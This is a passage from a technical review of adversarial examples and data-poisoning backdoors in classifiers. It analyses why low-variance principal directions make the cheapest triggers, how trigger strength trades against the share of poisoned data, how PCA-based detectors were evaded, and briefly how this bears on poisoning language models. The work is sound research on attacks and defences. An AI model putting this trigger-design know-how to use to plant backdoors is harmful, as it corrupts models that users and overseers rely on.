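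Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set with the non-robust features largely removed. To replace each original image, they altered a different, randomly chosen image until it produced nearly the same activations as the original in the second-to-last layer of the adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images gave 85.4% accuracy on the normal test set and 48% under attacks of length 0.25, compared with 95.3% and 4.5% for ordinary training on the original images. Since the training method was the same, the difference in robustness must come from the data.

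This evidence conflicts with Tanay and Griffin's explanation, in which boundary tilting is a form of overfitting. A pattern that one network had overfitted would not help another network classify new images. Shared features would also explain why a perturbation computed for one network often fools another. Among five network designs, those that learned best from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by the original network's perturbations.

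The experiment does not show that every adversarial perturbation works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others and teach a new network nothing useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the usefulness of non-robust features by applying a more demanding standard than accuracy on the original classification task. If these features are as useful as those of natural images, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

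### Attacks confined to directions in which the data vary

If networks are sensitive to the features they use, attacks should also work when the perturbed images have to stay close to the data manifold. Xiao, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), using two approximations of the manifold. One was a generative model, which turns a short code into an image. They encoded a test image, changed the code slightly in the way that most damaged the classifier's answer, and decoded the result.

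The generative attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.4%, compared with 5.4% for a standard attack by repeated gradient steps. On MNIST and ImageNet, the standard attack reduced accuracy more. The gap was far larger on adversarially trained networks, where CIFAR-10 accuracy was 50.2% under the standard attack and 8.5% under the generative one. These figures are not a like-for-like comparison, because a small change to the code can alter the pixels a great deal, which gave the generative attack more freedom to change the image.

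Their other approximation allows a fairer test. For each CIFAR-10 class, they computed the principal components of the training images and confined attacks of equal length to either the first 500 or the last 500 of the 3,072 components. The network had 92% accuracy on clean images. Attacks along the first components reduced this to 12%, attacks along the last components to 22%, and unrestricted attacks to 5%. The network was somewhat more sensitive along the directions in which the data vary most, but attacks along the lowest-variance directions did nearly as much damage.

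Xiao and colleagues conclude that attacks along the leading components are again stronger for adversarially trained networks. The figures in their text do not support this, because accuracy is lower under attacks along the last components (59%) than under attacks along the leading ones (66%).

According to *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022), a subspace's usefulness to an attacker depends on how much of the network's gradient lies in it. If the score is locally linear, halving the usable part of the gradient doubles the length of the step needed, and a subspace perpendicular to the gradient offers no attack. The variance of the data is not part of this condition. A random subspace with k of d dimensions typically keeps a fraction √(k/d) of the gradient's length, which is about 40% for 500 of 3,072. Xiao and colleagues do not report attacks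 restricted to a random subspace of this size, so their figures show which end of the spectrum is more exposed, but not whether either end is more exposed than average.

Shamir and colleagues found that off-manifold attacks were far more effective than on-manifold attacks on CIFAR-10, but the off-manifold attacks had many more directions to use. They also approximated a curved manifold around each image, whereas the principal components of a class are the same for all its images.

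According to *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), ordinary adversarial examples leave the data manifold, but others exist on it. Robustness to these on-manifold examples is essentially generalisation. An on-manifold example is an image that the data distribution could have produced and that the network misclassifies, so searching for one amounts to searching for an ordinary test error. High success rates on the manifold therefore do not explain why unrestricted attackers so often leave it.

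### Features that share too few dimensions

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) traces adversarial vulnerability to the way networks store the features they use. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all perpendicular to one another. The features then interfere, so activating one also changes the readings of others.

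Suppose an input lists the evidence for four classes, x₁ to x₄, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A network with only two hidden dimensions might store x₁ − x₃ and x₂ − x₄, and use these as the scores for classes 1 and 2 and their negatives as the scores for classes 3 and 4. For the input (0.6, 0.5, 0, 0), it correctly chooses class 1. If an attacker raises x₃ to 0.15, the score of class 1 falls to 0.45 and the network chooses class 2, although the correct label is still class 1. A network with four hidden dimensions could store each number separately, so that the change to x₃ would not affect the scores of classes 1 and 2.

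For linear networks of this kind, Stevinson and colleagues prove that the most efficient perturbation is proportional to Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s). The matrix Wₑ maps the input to the hidden layer, and the weights w_t and w_s read out the target class and the original class. In the four-class example, this perturbation raises x₂ and x₃ and lowers x₁ and x₄ by equal amounts.

They trained such networks and attacked them with gradient steps. The perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the predicted direction for six classes in two dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a similarity of about zero. When they gave the network as many hidden dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks changed its answer without also changing the correct label. Only 5% of perturbations transferred between networks with different random starts when the inputs were independent,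 but 98% transferred when strong correlations in the inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement of features.

In the version with independent inputs, every input coordinate has the same variance and no two are correlated, so the data vary equally in all directions. Attacks on these networks succeeded even though there was no low-variance direction to exploit.

Stevinson and colleagues also inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers, a common type of image network. For each successful attack, they compared two measures of how much the score of each other class changed, one estimated from the gradients and one predicted from the output weights. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer, but that layer reduced clean accuracy to 59%. With five dimensions, the correlation was 0.59 and accuracy was 87%. With ten, one for each class,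 the correlation was 0.16 and accuracy was 89%. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so interference between classes in the output layer cannot explain most of their structure. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

In their experiments on networks without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay, which removes leftover initial weights, made the form of an attack easier to predict from interference. Raising the decay coefficient from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used for its representation from 29 to 6, and increased the correlation between predicted and observed changes from 0.14 to 0.79. This correlation does not measure how short a perturbation suffices, so it does not show that weight decay made the networks easier to fool.

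They expect such perturbations to lie off the data manifold, because natural images do not activate features in the combinations that interference requires. If so, the features a network uses can make it fragile even though the attack produces inputs unlike any in the data. They infer this from their account and did not measure it.

### Idle and informative low-variance directions

The two views agree about a direction of low variance that also predicts the label. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a model with two equally common Gaussian classes, centred at μ and −μ, that share the covariance matrix Σ. The best classifier picks the class under which the input is more probable. The difference between the two log-probabilities is

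½(x + μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x + μ) − ½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) = 2μᵀΣ⁻¹x,

because the terms that do not involve both x and μ cancel. The best classifier is therefore linear, with weights w = Σ⁻¹μ. If the features are uncorrelated within each class, the weight of each feature is its mean divided by its variance.

Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.05 and variance 0.0001. Their weights are 1/1 = 1 and 0.05/0.0001 = 500. The distance from a class mean to the boundary is w·μ/‖w‖, or about 26/500 = 0.052. The accuracy is Φ(√26), so the classifier makes fewer than one error in a million.

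| Classifier | Weights | Accuracy | Distance from class mean to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | (1, 500) | nearly 100% | 0.052 |
| High-variance feature alone | (1, 0) | 84% | 1 |
| Low-variance feature alone | (0, 500) | nearly 100% | 0.05 |
| Both, after robust training (λ = 100) | (0.98, 4.5) | 89% | 0.26 |

The low-variance feature accounts for about 0.1% of the variance of the pooled data, yet the classifier relies almost entirely on it. This makes the classifier fragile, since a step of 0.052 along the feature is enough to change the label of an average input. Discarding the feature would move the boundary about 19 times further away but reduce accuracy by 16 percentage points.

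The last row of the table applies a formula that Ilyas and colleagues derive for training against an attacker. The classifier then behaves as if the covariance were

½Σ + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + Σ²/4),

where I is the identity matrix and λ falls as the attacker's permitted perturbation grows. The formula adds roughly the same amount to every variance. This hardly affects a variance of 1 but raises a variance of 0.0001 to 0.011, so the weight on the low-variance feature drops from 500 to 4.5. The value λ = 100 is only an illustration.

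Stopping ordinary training early would have a similar effect, because gradient descent is slow to build up weight along low-variance directions.

If the low-variance feature had the same mean in both classes, it would be uninformative, and the best classifier would give it zero weight, however small its variance. A classifier that estimates the means from n training examples will not get exactly zero. Its estimate of the mean of an uninformative feature with standard deviation s is typically off by about s/√n, and dividing by the variance s² gives a weight of about 1/(s√n). For s = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, the weight is about 100. If the classifier's only other feature is the high-variance one, this weight brings the boundary to within 0.01 of the class mean, while accuracy stays at 84%. A low-variance direction can therefore get a large weight because it is informative or because of sampling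 error, and in both cases a short step along it changes the label.

Removing an informative direction lowers a classifier's accuracy, but removing an idle one does not. The sign of the weight on an idle direction varies randomly between training samples, so a perturbation along that direction should often fail against a classifier trained on different data. A perturbation along an informative direction should transfer, because the weight has the same sign each time.

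Theorems about the loss in this Gaussian model do not distinguish low-variance directions that the classifier uses from those it does not. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total variance, an attacker does the least damage when the data vary equally in all directions. Xiao and colleagues find that the damage is infinite when some directions have no variance. Both measure damage by how improbable the perturbed input becomes under the model of its own class. A step along a low-variance direction that the classifier Σ⁻¹μ does not use makes the input very improbable but does not change the classifier's output.

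For deep networks, the relabelling experiment provides good evidence that many perturbations are informative, but Ilyas and colleagues did not measure how much the data vary along them. Xiao and colleagues selected directions by variance, and their attacks along the last 500 components were highly effective, but this alone does not show whether those components help the network to classify. Repeating the relabelling experiment with perturbations confined to those components would test this. If the components do not help, a network trained on the relabelled images should do no better than chance on clean images.

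## Why theory makes a low-variance direction the cheapest place for a trigger

An attacker who can poison the training data does not need to know which directions a clean network relies on, because the poisoned examples make the trigger predict the target label even if its direction carried no information before. But he does need to know how strong to make the trigger. Three theoretical papers find that, in simple models, the required strength is roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the clean data along the trigger. The weakest trigger that works therefore lies in the direction where the data vary least. The papers differ on whether the strength can shrink to zero, and only one of them tests the choice of direction on a deep network.

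### Moving triggered inputs away from clean ones

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) starts from the overlap between clean and triggered data. In its model, the attacker selects each training example with probability ρ, whatever its class, then adds the trigger αv to it and labels it 0. ρ is therefore the expected share of the whole training set that is poisoned. The learner estimates the probability that an input has label 1.

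Let p(x) be the density of clean inputs and f(x) the true probability of label 1. Since every triggered example has label 0, the best possible prediction on the poisoned data is

f_mix(x) = (1 − ρ) p(x) f(x) / [(1 − ρ) p(x) + ρ p(x − αv)].

Where triggered inputs are rare, the second term in the denominator is negligible and the prediction equals f(x), as on clean data. Where clean inputs are rare, the prediction is close to 0, which is what the attacker wants. A model that learns f_mix well can therefore achieve both of the attacker's aims, except where clean and triggered inputs overlap.

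The risk bounds of Wang and colleagues measure the cost of that overlap. The risk is the average error in the predicted probability. Let R be the poisoned model's risk on data like its training data, and let t be the probability that a clean input lies more than α/4 from its class mean along v, taking the larger value of the two classes. For absolute error, with a constant C,

risk on clean inputs ≤ (R + Ct)/(1 − ρ),

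risk on triggered inputs ≤ (R + Ct)/ρ.

A small ρ weakens the guarantee on triggered inputs, and a large ρ weakens the guarantee on clean inputs. For many learning methods, R tends to zero as the training set grows, but t depends only on the trigger and the clean data. If the data are Gaussian with standard deviation s along v, a trigger of length α gives t = 2Φ(−α/(4s)). For α = 1, t is 80% when s = 1 and about 1% when s = 0.1.

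They also prove a lower bound on both risks. If the trigger moves an input to a region where clean data are dense, some error remains however large the training set is.

### How short the trigger can be

For Gaussian classes with covariance Σ, Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker with a fixed trigger length should use the last principal component, because the bounds are smallest in that direction.

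In this analysis, an attack succeeds if the poisoned model's risk, on both clean and triggered inputs, shrinks as fast as a clean model's risk on clean inputs when the number of examples n grows. Along the last component, success requires α² to grow at least in proportion to ln n.

The upper bound shows where the logarithm comes from. The Gaussian tail t is at most exp(−α²/32s²). If a clean model's risk falls as n^(−γ), the tail keeps pace once

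α ≥ s √(32γ ln n).

With γ = ½, the bound gives a trigger length of 12 standard deviations for 10,000 examples and 17 for 100 million. The bound is loose, so a shorter trigger may be enough. The length grows with the number of examples, n, because the definition of success becomes stricter as the clean model improves. An attacker who accepts a fixed success rate, such as 90%, would not have to meet this stricter definition.

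If the clean data do not vary along some direction, t is zero for any α above zero. Wang and colleagues prove that a trigger along such a direction succeeds however short it is. They argue that image data often fill only a small part of the input space, and that this could explain why attacks work with triggers people cannot see. MNIST meets the zero-variance condition exactly, while CIFAR-10 meets it only approximately.

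"However short" means that the trigger's length is fixed while the training set grows without limit. The proof assumes that the learner learns the poisoned data at the same rate as the clean data. To do so, it must change its prediction from f(x) to 0 within a distance α, which is hard when α is tiny. For instance, a method that averages the labels of nearby examples will mix clean and triggered examples if the trigger is shorter than the averaging distance. For any training set and learner, there is usually a trigger length below which the attack fails.

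Wang and colleagues tested trigger directions on artificial two-dimensional data. The class means were (−3, 0) and (3, 0), with variance 3 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. They poisoned 20% of 100 training examples with triggers of three lengths at five angles, and classified test inputs by a weighted average of nearby labels. Errors on triggered inputs were lowest when the trigger was perpendicular to the line between the class means. That direction also had the lower variance, so the experiment does not show which property helped the attacker.

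On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues examined four published attacks on ResNet-18, a standard deep image network. They divided each attack's change in each dimension by the standard deviation of the data in that dimension. Three newer attacks made larger relative changes in low-variance dimensions than BadNets did, and they take this as support for their theory. But dividing by a small standard deviation makes any change look large, so even an attack that altered every dimension equally would produce the same pattern. They did not vary the trigger's direction while holding its length fixed.

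Their tests of trigger strength are more direct. They put a square patch in the lower right corner of the images and varied its brightness on a scale from 0 to 255. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate rose from 87% at a brightness of 15 to 99% at 30. On MNIST it was already 91% at a brightness of 3, probably because the corners of the digit images are almost always black.

Wang and colleagues extend the result for directions without variance to generative models. They took an image generator that receives class labels 0 to 9 as input and poisoned it by pairing an unused label, 10, with pictures of a 7 carrying a patch. The generator learned to produce patched 7s for label 10 and still produced ordinary digits for the other labels. No clean example contains label 10, so it serves as a direction in which the clean data never vary.

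### The weight a linear classifier gives to the trigger

Flynn and colleagues calculate the weights θ that a classifier learns when it scores an input x as θ·x and is trained with the penalty on large weights that most practitioners use. The two classes are equally common Gaussians with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The attacker adds αv to negative-class examples that make up a fraction ρ of the whole training set, and labels them positive.

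Multiplying each input x by its label y simplifies the problem. With z = yx, clean examples of both classes have mean μ, and poisoned examples have mean αv − μ. Training minimises the average of ½(1 − θ·z)² plus the penalty ½λ‖θ‖², which pushes every θ·z towards 1.

Suppose that μ has length 1, that the variance along it is also 1, and that μ and v are perpendicular principal components. Let s² be the variance along v. With far more examples than dimensions, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives two equations for the weight a along μ and the weight b along v:

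(λ + 2)a − ραb = 1 − 2ρ,

−ραa + (λ + s² + ρα²)b = ρα.

Solving them for the trigger weight gives

b = ρα(λ + 3 − 2ρ) / [(λ + 2)(λ + s²) + ρα²(λ + 2 − ρ)].

For a weak trigger, the α² term in the denominator is small, so b is nearly proportional to ρα/(λ + s²). The poisoned examples push the weight b up in proportion to ρα, while the penalty λ and the variance s² limit it. The variance matters because a weight along v adds noise of variance b²s² to the scores of clean examples, which increases the squared loss. Where clean data hardly vary, the classifier can raise the weight with almost no increase in its loss on clean examples.

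With λ = 0.1, ρ = 5% and α = 0.5, the trigger weight is 0.032 if s² = 1 and 0.29 if s² = 0.01. Reducing the variance by a factor of 100 makes the weight only nine times larger, mainly because λ limits the effect. Reducing the variance further, to zero, would raise the weight only to 0.32.

This limit separates the analysis from that of Wang and colleagues. With a fixed penalty, a trigger changes a linear classifier's score by αb, which is proportional to α² for weak triggers. The change approaches zero as α shrinks, even if the data have no variance along v, so an arbitrarily short trigger does not work.

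When the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of examples, Flynn and colleagues replace s² by τs², where the factor τ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on λ, Σ and the ratio of dimensions to examples. For a general trigger direction the weight depends on v only through

vᵀ(λI + τΣ)⁻¹v,

and it rises with this quantity at every trigger strength. Among unit vectors, the quantity is largest along the eigenvector of Σ with the smallest eigenvalue. They prove this minimum-eigenvector result for the squared loss and a trigger that is nearly unrelated to the class signal. For the logistic loss, which is more common in classification, they have only numerical evidence.

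### Why a stronger training trigger can weaken the attack

The trigger weight b grows with the training strength α only up to a point. In the example, it peaks at α = 4.7 for s² = 1 and at α = 1.5 for s² = 0.01. The table below shows b for more values of α, along with the attack's success rates when the trigger strength at test time is limited to 0.5. The rates come from the formula of Flynn and colleagues, assuming plentiful training data.

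| Training strength α | Trigger weight, s² = 1 | Trigger weight, s² = 0.01 | Attack success, s² = 1 | Attack success, s² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 17% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 19% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 22% | 24% |
| 15 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 19% | 19% |

An unpoisoned classifier would already send 16% of these inputs to the target class because the classes overlap, so an attack with a test strength of 0.5 is weak even in the better direction. If the attacker uses a strength of 1.5 in both training and testing, the attack succeeds on 74% of inputs when s² = 0.01 and on 25% when s² = 1.

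The decline at high strength occurs because a strong trigger needs only a small weight. The average score of a poisoned example is αb − a, and the squared loss is smallest when this score is 1, so a weight b of about (1 + a)/α is enough when α is very large. The classifier then recognises the strong training trigger but barely reacts to the weaker one at test time. Because this weight does not depend on s², the advantage of the low-variance direction has almost gone by α = 15.

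With the logistic loss, poisoned examples that have a high score contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so they do little to increase the trigger weight further. Flynn and colleagues prove that, as α grows, the weight falls towards zero at least as fast as (log α)/α.

Adding more poisoned examples can have a similar effect. A larger ρ increases the trigger weight at low strengths but reduces it at high strengths.

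Stronger training triggers also improve clean accuracy. Weakly triggered examples look like ordinary members of the negative class with the wrong label, so they reduce the weight a that separates the classes. Strongly triggered examples are easy to tell apart from ordinary ones, so they reduce a less. A larger a improves accuracy because weights learned from limited data contain random errors, which matter less when a is larger. With unlimited data, a change in a would hardly affect accuracy, because making a score larger does not change its sign. In a calculation based on CIFAR-10, Flynn and colleagues attribute about 20% of the variance of the classifier's score to random errors in the weights, and less than 1% to the trigger.

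### Tests on photographs

Flynn and colleagues tested these predictions on the aeroplane and car images in CIFAR-10, training on about 9,600 images. They set ρ to 5%. In their theory, ρ is a share of the whole training set, but their description of the image experiments could also mean 5% of the aeroplanes. The trigger was a 2-by-2-pixel patch in the top left corner. They varied its training strength from 0 to 1.5 and kept its test strength at 0.5, which changes each colour value in the patch by about 37 levels out of 255.

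For logistic regression, clean accuracy rose steadily with the training strength, while attack success rose to a peak and then fell. Artificial Gaussian data with the same means and covariance as the photographs gave nearly the same curves, and so did the theory. This agreement is unsurprising because a linear classifier depends mainly on the means and covariance of its data, and it does not show that a deep network would behave the same way.

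They therefore repeated the experiment with ResNet-18, training it on 25 different splits of the data. As before, clean accuracy rose with training strength, and attack success peaked and then declined. These results concern the corner patch and do not test the choice of direction.

They replaced the patch with principal components of the data. They calculated the covariance matrix within each class, averaged the two matrices, and picked 20 eigenvectors spread across the range of eigenvalues. They trained 25 networks with each eigenvector as the trigger, using a strength of 0.5 in both training and testing. The attack was most effective along the low-variance eigenvectors, as the linear theory predicts.

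This sweep is the most direct evidence that the result carries over to a deep network, because it varied only the trigger's direction and kept its length fixed. It also shows that the trigger need not be conspicuous, since a strength of 0.5 spread over 3,072 colour values changes a typical value by about two levels out of 255.

However, the low-variance eigenvectors are also the finest-grained, and ResNet-18's architecture might make fine patterns easier to learn whatever their variance. Training on artificial images in which the fine patterns have high variance and the smooth ones have low variance could separate the two explanations.

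Flynn and colleagues also do not describe a comparison with unpoisoned networks for each eigenvector, so it is hard to tell how much of the trigger's success comes from the poisoning and how much from sensitivity the network would have had anyway. This sensitivity is unlikely to explain all of the success, since a fixed pattern this faint would seldom fool a clean network on most images, but it could contribute to the trend.

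### Trading trigger strength against poisoned examples

An attacker who can alter fewer examples needs a stronger trigger. In the linear model of Flynn and colleagues, a weak trigger shifts the score by an amount proportional to ρα²/(λ + s²). Keeping this shift constant requires

α ∝ √((λ + s²)/ρ).

Cutting the number of poisoned examples by a factor of 100 therefore requires a trigger ten times as strong.

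Seddik and Seddik ask whether the exchange rate improves when a model can learn new features. They analyse a single neuron,

f(x) = w·x + ½β(u·x)² + c,

trained with the squared loss on two Gaussian classes and an unlimited amount of data. Their attacker changes a share ρ of one class only. With β fixed at zero the neuron is a linear classifier. In the other case, they point u at the trigger and let training choose β.

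In the linear case, the poisoned examples shift the weights towards the trigger in proportion to ρα. The trigger moves a test input a distance α in that direction, so the score changes in proportion to ρα². When the model includes the squared term, training makes β roughly proportional to ρα². The term multiplies β by the squared displacement, α², so the score changes in proportion to ρα⁴.

For a target success rate q, a small ρ and a trigger unrelated to the class signal, they obtain

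α = (1/T) √(e/ρ) for the linear classifier,

α = (1/T) (2e/ρ)^(1/4) for the neuron with a learned feature,

where e = 2κ/(1 − κ) and κ = S(S + Φ⁻¹(q))/(1 + 2S²). As before, S is the Mahalanobis norm of the class centre, and T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) is that of the trigger direction.

If v is a principal component with standard deviation s, then T = 1/s, and the required strength is proportional to s in both cases. Seddik and Seddik repeat their slip about the Mahalanobis norm when they write that a trigger along a high-variance direction needs less strength.

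When S = 1.5, clean accuracy is 93%. For a 90% success rate with 1% of the class poisoned, the trigger must be 25 standard deviations long for the linear classifier and 6 for the neuron with a learned feature. With 0.01% poisoned, these lengths rise to 251 and 19. If the standard deviation along v is 0.01, a trigger of 19 standard deviations has a length of only 0.19.

The trigger size needed, measured in standard deviations, is the same in every direction. This is because Seddik and Seddik impose no penalty on the weights, so whitening the data, which gives every direction the same variance, changes nothing in their model. Low-variance directions help the attacker because a standard deviation is shorter there and the attacker's limit applies to the trigger's Euclidean length. If the limit were a number of standard deviations, as it would be for a defence that measures Mahalanobis distance,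 low-variance directions would offer no advantage.

The attack barely changes clean accuracy. To first order in ρ, the poisoning raises the error rate of one class and lowers that of the other by the same amount, so the average error rate changes only in proportion to ρ².

The assumption that u points straight at the trigger is idealised. When Seddik and Seddik trained u together with the other weights, with 10% of the class poisoned, its overlap with the trigger reached 95% of the maximum for a trigger of 4 standard deviations and 64% for one of 16. Their analysis suggests that the fourth-root law applies when the overlap exceeds about ρ^(1/4) of the maximum, or 32% when ρ is 1%. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions typically has an overlap of only 2%, so a network whose features don't change during training should follow the linear law.

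Their experiments support the two exponents. They estimated means and covariances from pairs of classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (a collection of clothing images), then searched for the weakest trigger that reached a success rate of 60% or 90%. The required strength scaled roughly as ρ^(−1/2) for the linear model and as ρ^(−1/4) for the neuron. But they describe the training points as random draws from Gaussian distributions with those means and covariances, so the fit is only weak evidence about real photographs. In a separate comparison, neural networks that learned features needed weaker triggers at every poison fraction than networks with frozen features.

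These image-based tests provide no evidence about low-variance directions. To imitate a stealthy attacker, Seddik and Seddik placed the trigger on the leading principal component, which, according to their own formula, is the least favorable direction for a trigger of a given length.

They also connect their result with a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, which they say found that the number of documents needed to poison a language model stays nearly constant as the training corpus grows. The fourth-root law explains this only in part. If the corpus grows 10,000-fold and the number of poisoned documents stays the same, ρ falls 10,000-fold and the trigger has to become ten times as strong, compared with a hundred times in the linear case. If the trigger's strength is fixed, the number of poisoned documents still has to grow in proportion to the corpus.

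### Spare capacity and strong features

Two other accounts of why backdoors work do not involve variance. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Manoj and Blum (2021) measure how many poisoned examples a model can memorise in addition to learning its ordinary task. They find that linear models with more parameters than the task needs can memorise more of these examples and are easier to attack.

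Directions in which clean data has no variance are one source of spare capacity, because training can store a trigger in the weights along them without reducing clean accuracy. A decision boundary can tilt along these directions without losing accuracy for the same reason, but when the training set contains poisoned examples, tilting the boundary also lowers the training loss.

The two accounts differ for models with other kinds of spare capacity. A large network may be able to memorise an unusual combination of common patterns, even if the data vary a lot along every direction involved. On the capacity account, such a network is vulnerable whether or not the data have low-variance directions. This does not conflict with the results of Flynn and colleagues, who compare trigger directions within one model and do not claim that an attack needs a low-variance direction.

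Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) argue that a backdoor is a strong spurious feature, according to the brief account by Seddik and Seddik. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. On this view, a poisoned network learns the trigger as it would any other pattern that predicts the label well.

This fits the linear theory closely. In the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, the best classifier weights each uncorrelated feature by its mean divided by its variance. Poisoning changes the mean along the trigger direction from zero to ρα, and the weight of a weak trigger is proportional to ρα/(λ + s²). A long trigger can be a strong feature in any direction, and a short one can be too if the variance along its direction is small.

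A backdoor in a low-variance direction therefore combines the two views of where classifiers are sensitive. Before the attack, the direction may be idle, and the clean data do little to determine the weight along it. The poisoned examples then make the direction informative.

### Where the assumptions matter

All these results assume that the trigger has little to do with the difference between the classes. Flynn and colleagues require vᵀΣᵏμ to be close to zero for k = 0, 1, 2, and so on. They justify this by noting that a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any given vector, and that a small patch is not designed to resemble a class.

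However, the last principal component is determined by the data and may carry class information. In the two-pixel example at the start, the classes differ only along the lower-variance direction. The minimum-eigenvector result does not apply there, because its assumption rules out the lowest-variance direction, which is where the theorem would otherwise place the trigger.

The effect then depends on the sign of r, the cosine of the angle between the trigger and the class signal after whitening. Seddik and Seddik give the share of triggered inputs that an unpoisoned classifier sends to the target class as Φ(−S − αTr). With S = 1.5 and a trigger of 3 standard deviations, the share is 7% if r = 0 and 93% if r = −1. When r = −1, the trigger is a universal perturbation, and the attacker needs no poisoning. If r is positive, the trigger pushes inputs further into their own class, and the poisoned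 examples have to overcome the clean examples' effect on the classifier.

The upper bounds of Wang and colleagues allow the trigger to overlap somewhat with the class signal, but the trigger must then be longer. If it points from the target class towards the other class, its length must be at least four times the distance between the class means, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the trigger and the line joining them. A short trigger along a low-variance direction can fail this condition if that direction also separates the classes.

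The exact results also cover only two classes, and Flynn and colleagues leave more classes to future work. With ten classes, it would probably still be easy to find a trigger nearly perpendicular to the class signal, since the differences between the class means span at most nine of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions. But one trigger may have to redirect images from nine different classes, some of which look much less like the target class than others. The eigenvector sweep used only aeroplanes and cars, so it doesn't show whether the same directions would be the most efficient for all nine.

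The Gaussian assumption affects both the trigger's required length and the choice of direction. Wang and colleagues note that their argument also works for other distributions whose density falls steadily with distance from the class mean. If the tails are heavier than Gaussian, as with Student's t-distribution, their upper bound requires a trigger whose length grows as a power of n instead of √(ln n).

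Real images may not satisfy even this weaker condition, because their distribution can be curved or hollow. Suppose that the clean data form a ring, with every point within 0.001 of a circle of radius 1. The standard deviation is 0.71 in every direction. Shifting the ring sideways by 0.1 moves about 99% of its points off the original ring, so a sufficiently flexible classifier could learn to recognise the shifted points. This trigger is only 0.14 standard deviations long, although the variance alone suggests that it must be several standard deviations long. For deep networks on curved data, the last principal component may therefore be a good direction for a trigger, but not the one that allows the shortest trigger.

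## Where measured perturbations lie among the principal components

A backdoor attacker can choose the trigger's direction in advance, but the direction of an efficient adversarial perturbation depends on what the model learned from clean data. Perturbations should lie largely along the last principal components if classifiers are sensitive mainly in directions where the data hardly vary, but they could lie anywhere in the ranking if classifiers are sensitive along the features they use. Researchers have measured where perturbations lie since 2016, and their results seem to conflict, partly because they measured different things.

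### Whitened images and MNIST's blank border

In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) whitened clean and adversarial images and computed the variance of each image's coefficients on the last principal components. They used the components from the 700th of 784 onward on MNIST, the 2,500th of 3,072 onward on CIFAR-10, and the 10,000th of 12,288 onward on Tiny-ImageNet.

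Hendrycks and Gimpel used two attacks. The fast gradient sign attack raises or lowers every pixel value by the same amount, here 10/255 of the full range, and the iterative attack takes many steps of 1/255. With the first, every adversarial image had a higher variance on the late components than the clean images, on all three datasets. With the second, a randomly chosen adversarial image had a higher variance than a randomly chosen clean one 100% of the time on MNIST, 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 92.4% on Tiny-ImageNet, where chance would be 50%. They concluded that adversarial images put abnormal emphasis on low-ranked components.

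Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the measurement with a stronger attack, which searches for the shortest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. They averaged the absolute value of each component's coefficient over many images. On MNIST, they also found no difference on the first components and a large difference on the late ones.

Carlini and Wagner traced the difference between clean and adversarial MNIST images to the blank border around the digits, which makes up most of the last components. The last 74 components together hold less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance, but typical attacks put small non-zero values there. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, they found no detectable difference.

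Adversarial perturbations don't have to change the late components either. Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples that left all of them unchanged. Hendrycks and Gimpel had earlier failed to make adversarial images whose late coefficients had a normal variance, for every MNIST digit and 92% of CIFAR-10 images, probably because their search was too weak.

### Energy, sensitivity and relative size

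The border explains the MNIST result but not the 92.8% on CIFAR-10. Separating three quantities shows how that figure can be compatible with Carlini and Wagner's finding. Let u be a principal component, s the standard deviation of the clean data along it, δ a perturbation and f the classifier's score.

- The energy of δ in the component is (u·δ)²/‖δ‖², the share of its squared length that lies along u.
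- The sensitivity of the classifier is |u·∇f|, the change in the score per unit step along u.
- The relative size of δ is |u·δ|/s, its extent along u in standard deviations of the data.

For a linear classifier, the shortest perturbation is parallel to the weight vector, so the share of its energy in each component is proportional to the squared sensitivity. This doesn't hold for the fast gradient sign attack, which changes every pixel by the same amount regardless of how much each one affects the score. Relative size also depends on the perturbation's length. If an attacker makes δ ten times longer, its relative size in each component grows tenfold, while the share of its energy there stays the same.

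MNIST is an extreme case. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations had a mean length of 2.05 on an undefended network. A perturbation of this length spread evenly over the 784 components would move the image by 0.073 along each, and the last 74 would hold 9.4% of its energy, equal to their share of the components. Since the variance of a pixel between 0 and 1 cannot exceed ¼, the standard deviation of the data along those 74 components averages less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. The perturbation would therefore move the image by more than 30 trillion standard deviations along a typical one of them.

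Colour photographs are less extreme. The table below describes invented data with 3,072 components and a total variance of 200. The three groups of components account for 70%, 29% and 1% of that variance. The classifier is linear, with the weights shown. The perturbation moves the image by 10/255 (0.039) along every component, in whichever direction helps the attacker. Its length is 2.2, the same as a fast gradient sign step of 10/255 on CIFAR-10.

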